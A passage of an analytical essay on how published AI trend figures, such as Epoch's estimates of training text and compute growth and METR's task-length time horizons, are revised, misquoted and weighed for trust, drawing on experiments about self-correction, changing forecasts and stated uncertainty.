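| AI Index, April 2024 | High-quality text runs out by 2024 | Epoch, 2022 | Not yet published |
| *International AI Safety Report*, February 2026 | About 10 trillion tokens of high-quality public text | Matches Epoch, 2022 | Yes, an effective stock of 300 trillion (June 2024) |
| Same | Datasets grow 2.5x a year | Matches Epoch, 2024 | Yes, 2.7x (September 2025) |
| Same | Training compute grows 5x a year | Matches Epoch's frontier estimate | No |
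| Same | Task length doubles every seven months | METR, March 2025 | Yes for recent models, 131 days (January 2026) |
| Same | Best models succeed half the time on tasks of just over two hours | Matches METR's result for GPT-5 | Yes, 5 hours 20 minutes (January 2026) |
| *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Some abilities double every eight months | The institute's own, November 2025 | No, but 4.7 months followed in February 2026 |

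The estimate of the text stock is the oldest number in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report puts high-quality public text at about 10 trillion tokens and describes models as "already training on datasets approaching this limit". Alibaba had passed that limit the previous spring, when it trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens. Epoch's 2024 inputs give 51 to 204 trillion usable tokens, even before counting repeated training on the same text. But the report's 2.5x growth rate for datasets matches the 2024 study. The report therefore seems to combine Epoch's older estimate of supply with its newer estimate of demand, which makes text look scarcer than it does in either study.

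Publication lag better explains the time horizon figures. METR released TH1.1 five days before the report came out, too late for a document of that size to include it, and the report's chart of benchmark scores ends in November 2025. Its writers acknowledge the problem in general terms, calling reviews like theirs "static snapshots in a rapidly moving field". Still, they describe seven months as the doubling time "in recent years", although even METR's older tasks gave 165 days, or about five and a half months, for models since 2023.

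This affects the report's main projection that AI could complete software tasks lasting several days by 2030. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes. Doubling every seven months would bring that to about 79 hours, or ten working days, by the start of 2030, while doubling every 131 days would bring it to about 2,100 hours, roughly a working year. Both figures assume the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon, and nobody knows whether either rate will last that long. But a government that prepares only for the slower projection could be badly unprepared if growth is faster.

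The Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report* then repeated the projection with its condition and dates intact, adding that this was the scenario in which AI becomes "a real threat to jobs". The newspaper made no mistake, but it relied on an official summary of a METR result that METR had just updated, and readers had no way to know about the update.

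Two figures in the same report appear to conflict, though neither is a revision of the other. According to its key points, the training compute of the largest models could grow 125-fold by 2030, but a later page gives roughly 3,000-fold. At 5x a year, 125-fold growth takes three years and 3,000-fold growth takes about five, so the two figures presumably start from different years. Anyone who quotes only one could be off by a factor of about 25.

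The UK AI Security Institute presented its own revision more clearly, giving the old and new figures and their dates in a single paragraph. In February 2026, it estimated that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete at 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. It described this as around half its November estimate of eight months, and later added that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had significantly outperformed even the new trend. Readers who open only the earlier summary will still find the eight-month figure.

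Measurement organizations sometimes use each other's old figures too. In METR's March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues wrote that training compute was doubling every 6 to 10 months. The range matches Epoch's 2022 study, but by May 2024 Epoch's estimate was five to six months. In the same sentence, Kwa and colleagues wrote that compute for leading language models had grown at least 10,000-fold since GPT-2. That is more than 13 doublings in about 73 months, or one every five and a half months at most, which is faster than the range they gave. The error didn't affect METR's time horizons, which don't depend on compute growth, but it shows that even specialists don't always look for the latest estimate of a background figure.

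### The 44x claim and the EU's compute threshold

A claim about training compute was off by much more. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026* (2026), Epoch had found that median frontier training compute grew about 44x a year between 2023 and 2026, up from 3.8x a year before that. But Epoch's dashboard still showed 5x a year in November 2026.

Arithmetic also rules out the claim, because the median model's training compute can't have grown 44x a year for long without overtaking the largest model's. Google's Gemini Ultra took 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2023, a figure that Stanford HAI also gives. Growing 44x a year from there, a leading model would have used about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP by July 2025, about 40 times as much as Grok 4, the largest known run. By May 2026, it would have needed over 100 times what the largest data center could complete in three months.

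Tech Jack Solutions admits that it has no working link to a source for the 44x figure, so we can only guess where it came from. It could be the 4.4x annual growth that one of Epoch's pages gives for notable models, with the decimal point missing. It could also be growth over all three years, which would be about 3.5x a year. The article isn't consistent about what the number means, since its summary describes compute as growing 44 times faster than the earlier baseline.

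The article aimed the claim at people who have to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the act, a general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer then has extra duties. A revised growth rate can't make this threshold wrong, because the threshold is a fixed amount of compute. It can change how soon a developer expects to cross it:

years to cross = log(10²⁵ ÷ present compute) ÷ log(yearly growth)

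A developer whose largest model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would cross the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in 20 months if its training compute grew 4x a year, and in 17 months at 5x. Epoch's revisions since 2022 therefore make little difference to a compliance plan. At 44x a year, the same developer would expect to cross in seven months and might spend money on lawyers a year too early.

Tech Jack Solutions reported that Epoch's count of models above the threshold had risen from 12 to more than 30 in twelve days. It warned compliance teams that the older count was out of date, but acknowledged that a change in methodology might partly explain the increase. That seems much more likely than 18 new models of that size in under two weeks. Neither count determines who has to comply, because a developer's duties depend on the compute it used, which it knows, rather than on Epoch's estimate.

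Outside estimates matter more to regulators who want to find developers that haven't come forward. Epoch estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about half the threshold, so the model would exceed the threshold if the true figure were slightly more than twice as high. Epoch's estimate for AlphaGo Zero changed by a factor of about 300. An old or mistaken estimate for one model could therefore harm enforcement more than an old growth rate.

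The AI Index and the International AI Safety Report inform policymakers but don't bind them, and there is no clear public example of a law or official decision that rested on a superseded trend figure. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because governments rarely publish the calculations behind a decision, and an official who planned around "several days by 2030" would have had little reason to record which version of METR's trend the figure came from.

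## Whether open revision builds or erodes trust

Readers who compare an old headline figure with its replacement may conclude that the publisher is careful, or that it was guessing all along. Their conclusion reflects their trust in the publisher, but it should depend on the publisher's trustworthiness, meaning how much confidence its record has earned. Readers might place undeserved confidence in a publisher that never admitted a mistake and too little in one that corrected every mistake.

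### Five tests of an open revision

A revision is fully open if the publisher:

1. announces the change
2. gives the reason for it
3. shows the old and new figures side by side
4. keeps the old version available
5. releases the data

| Revision | Announced | Reason given | Old beside new | Old version kept | Data released |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Epoch's 2024 text study | Yes, but not on the 2022 page | Yes | Central dates only | Yes | Partly |
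| METR's TH1.1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except private tasks and individual human times |
| METR's March 2026 correction | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a chart | Recoverable from the data | Same as TH1.1 |
| Epoch's trends dashboard | Only a date of last update | In separate articles | No | No | Mostly |

TH1.1 comes closest to passing all five. METR explained why it had changed its tasks, put the old and new doubling times in one table, and published the data for both versions. But it re-estimated scores for only 14 of its 33 models. It could have rerun some of the remaining 19, but others were no longer publicly available.

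For the March correction, METR published the formula with and without the mistaken penalty, the strength of the penalty, and a chart of every model's horizon before and after. Anyone with the data can put the penalty back and reproduce the old numbers. METR also acknowledged that finding one mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others", and looked for others in the same post.

In their 2024 study, Villalobos and colleagues compare their new result with the old one and name the two findings that changed the result. They give the old date as 2024, which is more candid than repeating "likely before 2026" from their earlier abstract. But they compare only the central dates, so the comparison doesn't show that Epoch had become much less sure.

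The dashboard does worst at disclosing revisions, mainly because Epoch designed it to show the latest values. It gives the date of the last update, but returning readers can't see which numbers changed. It used to include Epoch's text projection, and readers couldn't tell from the dashboard alone whether Epoch had withdrawn the projection or just stopped featuring it. Printing each number's previous value below it would fix most of this.

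### What a publisher gains and risks

Publishers that revise openly often give up results they would have liked to keep. METR's correction cut the longest time horizon it had reported by two and a half hours. Epoch pushed back a date that had made headlines two months earlier. An organization that cared mostly about attention would have had good reason to leave these numbers unchanged, so the revisions are some evidence that METR and Epoch follow the data.

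The direction of the revisions is also weak evidence about bias. TH1.1 made recent progress look faster, and the March correction made it look slightly slower. Epoch raised its estimate of growth in AI chips and later lowered it. A publisher that skewed its figures towards alarm would presumably revise mostly in one direction, but so would an honest publisher if new data kept moving its estimates the same way.

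Open revision also lets outsiders find faults that the publisher didn't point out. A fairly serious criticism of TH1.1 is that its faster trend depends heavily on a lower score for GPT-4, and outsiders can make this criticism only because METR published both sets of scores.

However, disclosures also give critics material to quote, and an organization that published only a chart and a headline would have been harder to attack. When METR compared time horizons across different kinds of work, a critic quoted by Transformer dismissed the comparison partly because many of the task lengths were "guesstimated by task annotators". METR has also said that it estimated the length of most of its longest tasks, and it has described its 80% horizon as an "afterthought/robustness check", although forecasters and critics now base arguments on it.

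A more worrying objection is that an organization can keep revising any projection so that its dates never count as wrong, even if each revision is reasonable by itself. Epoch replaced its text projection just as the original dates were arriving. If developers still have plenty of text in 2028, Epoch could announce that even more of the web has turned out to be usable.

Keeping the old version is the best protection against this, because anyone can still count the 2022 date as a miss, whatever Epoch publishes later. A revision made before the outcome is known is a new claim that can also fail. The publisher shouldn't get credit for a successful prediction if it revises afterwards, since that revision only explains the failure.

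The last objection is that people remember the first number published. If so, a revision may do little to correct what they believe, since old figures keep circulating long after their publishers have replaced them.

### Experiments on self-correction

Nobody seems to have tested how people react to a revised AI trend, but psychologists have studied similar situations. In *No harm in being self-corrective* (2021), Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer analyzed the answers of 337 people who had read an interview with an invented psychologist. In one version, he volunteered that an old study had weaknesses and was probably not quite right. In another, he insisted that it had none. Readers of the self-critical version rated his integrity and goodwill higher, and rated his expertise and the credibility of his future research about the same.

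A second experiment added a version in which the researcher didn't comment on the reliability of the old study. On a six-point scale, credibility averaged 4.28 after self-criticism, 4.24 after no comment and 3.63 after a denial of any doubt. Self-criticism therefore hardly raised credibility compared with no comment. Denying doubt lowered it by about two thirds of a standard deviation, a substantial effect.

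The first experiment also varied whether the psychologist promised to adopt reforms such as sharing data. The psychologist's average credibility rating was about 2.9 after refusing and about 4.2 after promising some reforms. Promising many reforms did not raise it further. A publisher could therefore probably gain trust by promising a few reforms, without becoming much more trustworthy.

Altenmüller and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which readers rated a science blogger lower on expertise but higher on integrity and goodwill after the blogger admitted an error. They suggest that readers attributed the psychologist's doubts to better methods and the blogger's error to carelessness. If they are right, Epoch's 2024 revision, which followed new research, should hurt perceived competence less than METR's March correction, which fixed a mistake in its code.

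### Experiments on changing forecasts

Weather forecasters face a closer version of the problem when they decide whether to change a forecast people have already heard. In *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, Burgeno and Joslyn (2020) asked students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. In each round, a student saw Monday's and then Tuesday's forecast for Wednesday, gave their advice, and learned how much snow had fallen. Students lost 2 points for advising a school to close, and 6 points for advising it to stay open if at least six inches fell. They earned money for the points they kept.

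The researchers varied whether Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's and whether it turned out to be right. They measured the effect on trust using Cohen's d, which expresses differences in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 is a large one.

| Students | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when it was wrong | Advantage of "changed but right" over "unchanged but wrong" |
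| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 363 | 0.24 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 162 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.19 |
| 158 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.10 (not significant) |

In all three experiments, being wrong reduced trust more than changing the forecast did. Changing it reduced trust most in the last experiment, where every change crossed the six-inch line and so reversed the advice a student should give. Whether a revision changes decisions may matter for AI figures too. Epoch's small revisions to its estimates of training compute growth would hardly change anyone's plans, but moving the projected date of a text shortage by four years could.

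Distrust also didn't build up much. In the first experiment, each fictional forecaster issued a series of six pairs of forecasts and changed either all of them or none. Trust fell steadily over the series in only one of the eight cases that Burgeno and Joslyn checked.

Changing a forecast may even increase trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, repeated the task with 398 students and 130 pairs of forecasts based on historical records. Each extra inch of difference between the forecasts lowered the odds of a worse trust rating by about 7%, while each inch of error raised them by about 15%. Students seem to have taken a changed forecast as a useful warning that the weather was uncertain, and they chose to close schools more often. Large changes tended to come with a high chance of heavy snow, which might explain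 part of the result.

Half of the students also saw the probability of six inches or more. They trusted the forecasts slightly more than the other half did (an average of 3.99 out of 6, compared with 3.82), lost less trust when a forecast was wrong, and made better decisions.

These experiments suggest that people rely more on a revised forecast than on the original. When students estimated the snowfall themselves, they gave the second forecast about seven times as much weight as the first in the first 2020 experiment and about ten times as much in 2023. But every student saw both forecasts, whereas someone who read in April 2024 that AI was running out of text may not have seen the new date in June.

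### Experiments on stated uncertainty

A publisher can prepare readers for a revision by giving a range from the start, provided the range doesn't reduce their trust. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested whether ranges reduce trust in four online experiments with 4,249 people. Some read a plain number, such as the number of unemployed people in the UK. Others also read a numerical range, or a sentence saying that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

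| Added to the number | Effect on trust in the number | Effect on trust in the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| Verbal warning | −0.55 | −0.21 |

In a further experiment with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website, adding a range to the unemployment rate had no significant effect on trust in the number or in the statisticians. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) reports similar results for COVID-19 statistics from a survey experiment with 10,519 people. Communicating uncertainty may have slightly reduced trust in the number, but it did not reduce trust in its source.

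METR's ranges are very wide, and one of the online experiments tested a similarly wide one. The example in the experiment was a fall in unemployment of 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is almost 13 times the bottom, about the same ratio as in METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6. Readers who saw the range together with the central figure trusted the number about as much as readers who saw no range. The range reduced trust when it appeared without the central figure.

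An average effect near zero can hide disagreement, though, because a publisher may gain some readers' trust while losing that of others. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews older studies of environmental risks in which between 25% and 49% of people saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8% and 20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence.

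### How far the experiments carry over

The students in the snow experiments learned within minutes whether a forecast was right, but readers of AI projections may wait years. For some questions, such as whether a developer has used up the stock of text, they may never find out. If being wrong reduces trust more than changing a forecast does, a publisher that revises early should eventually be trusted more than one that doesn't, but only by readers who are still paying attention when the outcome is known.

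The experiments on ranges mostly concerned official statistics about the present. BBC readers rated the trustworthiness of the statisticians above 5 out of 7 whichever version they saw, and a young nonprofit can't count on that much trust. The experiments also didn't involve an organization that had already revised the same number several times.

The COVID-19 pandemic offers a less controlled but more realistic comparison. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, a review of how governments used computer models, describes how influential models from Imperial College and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation greatly overestimated deaths and hospital admissions. The errors made headlines, and some critics were especially angry about how the modelers had handled and presented uncertainty. This suggests that a publisher can better defend a projection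 that turns out to be wrong if it gave clear ranges and conditions.

The finding most likely to carry over to AI trend projections is that false confidence reduces trust. It fits the loss of trust when doubt was denied in the interviews, the large loss after wrong forecasts, and the small loss from giving a range. The experiments give much less reason to think that revising a projection makes people trust its publisher more than they did before.

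### METR's productivity study

METR's study of whether AI makes programmers faster shows what can happen to a revision that passes all five tests. In early 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers list tasks they planned to do, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers thought it had sped them up. METR began a second study that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the results in February, next to the old ones:

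| Study | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

METR warned readers not to rely on the new estimates. Some developers had refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

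The missing tasks could easily change the result. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Suppose such tasks make up a tenth of the new developers' work, measured by how long it would take without AI. AI saves 90% of the time on those and 4% on the rest, so the overall saving is

0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 4% ≈ 13%

That is three times the published estimate. The one-tenth share is invented, but the example shows why METR thinks its figures probably understate the benefit of AI.

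Readers misunderstood the update even though METR had called the data unreliable. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects claims that METR had found an 18% productivity boost. The 18% came from only ten developers, and its confidence interval included zero. METR's wording added to the confusion by describing "a speedup of -18%", which would literally be a slowdown.

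METR's own summary, in its progress report, was also a little bolder than the update. METR wrote that the new data suggested recent models "cause material acceleration", but added that the method was "now unreliable". The update had called the same data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

Other people missed the revision for a while. In *an update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, a blogger recalls that the original slowdown result was "all over the place" but has only just found the February update. This is one person's experience, but one would expect a surprising result to spread faster than a complicated retreat from it.

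The released data led to useful work. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. TFD then had to correct an error in the calculation, which suggests that METR's outside checkers also revise their work in public.

### What critics and users do

There seems to be no published survey of how much people trust Epoch or METR, so the only direct evidence is how their critics and users behave, and most of them are unusually well informed.

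Naam thinks METR's best-known chart is badly misleading, but calls the people at METR and similar organizations "competent, smart, dedicated, honest" and credits METR for working on the gap between its tests and real work. The essay's harshest word, "irresponsible", is for Anthropic, for making METR redact evidence. Burgeno and Joslyn's 2023 paper distinguishes calculative trust, which is confidence in the quality of the information, from relational trust, which is confidence in the source's intentions. Naam has lost much calculative trust in METR's chart but still has relational trust in METR.

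Outsiders have also used METR's data to redo its analysis. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a forum post, used a statistical model from educational testing that lets tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. It gave a doubling time of 4.3 months, the same as METR's 131 days. But steady exponential growth and several other curves fitted the data about equally well and gave different projections. AI would reach month-long tasks in September 2028 on the exponential curve and in November 2027 on an accelerating one.

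The post also accused METR of overstating 80% horizons roughly tenfold. METR staff replied in the comments that the post had misdescribed their method, and its author conceded the point, but the two sides still disagreed about the numbers. For what was probably Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes, while the post's preferred estimate was 5 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent models. Open data let outsiders confirm the trend, but also showed that estimates of the level differed more than tenfold, which was not apparent from the headline.

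This exchange is probably better evidence of METR's trustworthiness than any compliment, because METR let a stranger test its work and replied with specific objections. The test was limited, though. The public data contain only one average human time per task, so the post couldn't account for uncertainty in those times, and ErnestScribbler later had a similar difficulty. Most readers can't follow such an argument and have to assume that somebody would have noticed a serious problem, which is reasonable only while capable people keep checking.

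Developers, journalists and governments have kept using the figures after each revision. Anthropic gave METR access to its staff and internal data months after the March correction, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* relied on METR's doubling time. Epoch AI has adopted a method from METR's Amy Deng, in which AI models estimate how long an engineer would need to reproduce a piece of code.

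Continued use is only modest evidence of trust, because there are few alternatives. People who still quote a superseded figure may not know it was revised, so their behavior can't show how they would react to the revision. On balance, revising openly has made Epoch and METR easier to check and therefore more trustworthy, and it hasn't visibly driven away the people who depend on them. Its effect on wider public opinion is unknown.

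### Funding and access

Some distrust of these organizations has nothing to do with revised figures. Epoch released its mathematics benchmark FrontierMath in November 2024 but didn't disclose that OpenAI had funded it until that December, around the time OpenAI announced o3's record score on the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, and some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about its role. Epoch co-founder Tamay Besiroglu later called the lack of transparency a mistake and said Epoch's contract had prevented earlier disclosure.

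The five tests would not have caught this, since Epoch hadn't changed a number. It damaged relational trust because people who learned about the funding late had reason to wonder what else they hadn't heard. It is fair to ask who pays for Epoch's work and who sees it in advance, but the funding isn't evidence that Epoch miscounted the world's text or fitted a trend badly. Anyone can check much of that work without trusting Epoch's motives. Motives matter more for judgments that outsiders can't easily check, such as what share of web text is good enough to train on.

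METR's assessment of Anthropic raised a similar concern about a company's influence, but METR disclosed the redactions when it published the report. Readers could therefore account for the missing evidence from the start, whereas with FrontierMath they had to reconsider a benchmark they had already accepted.
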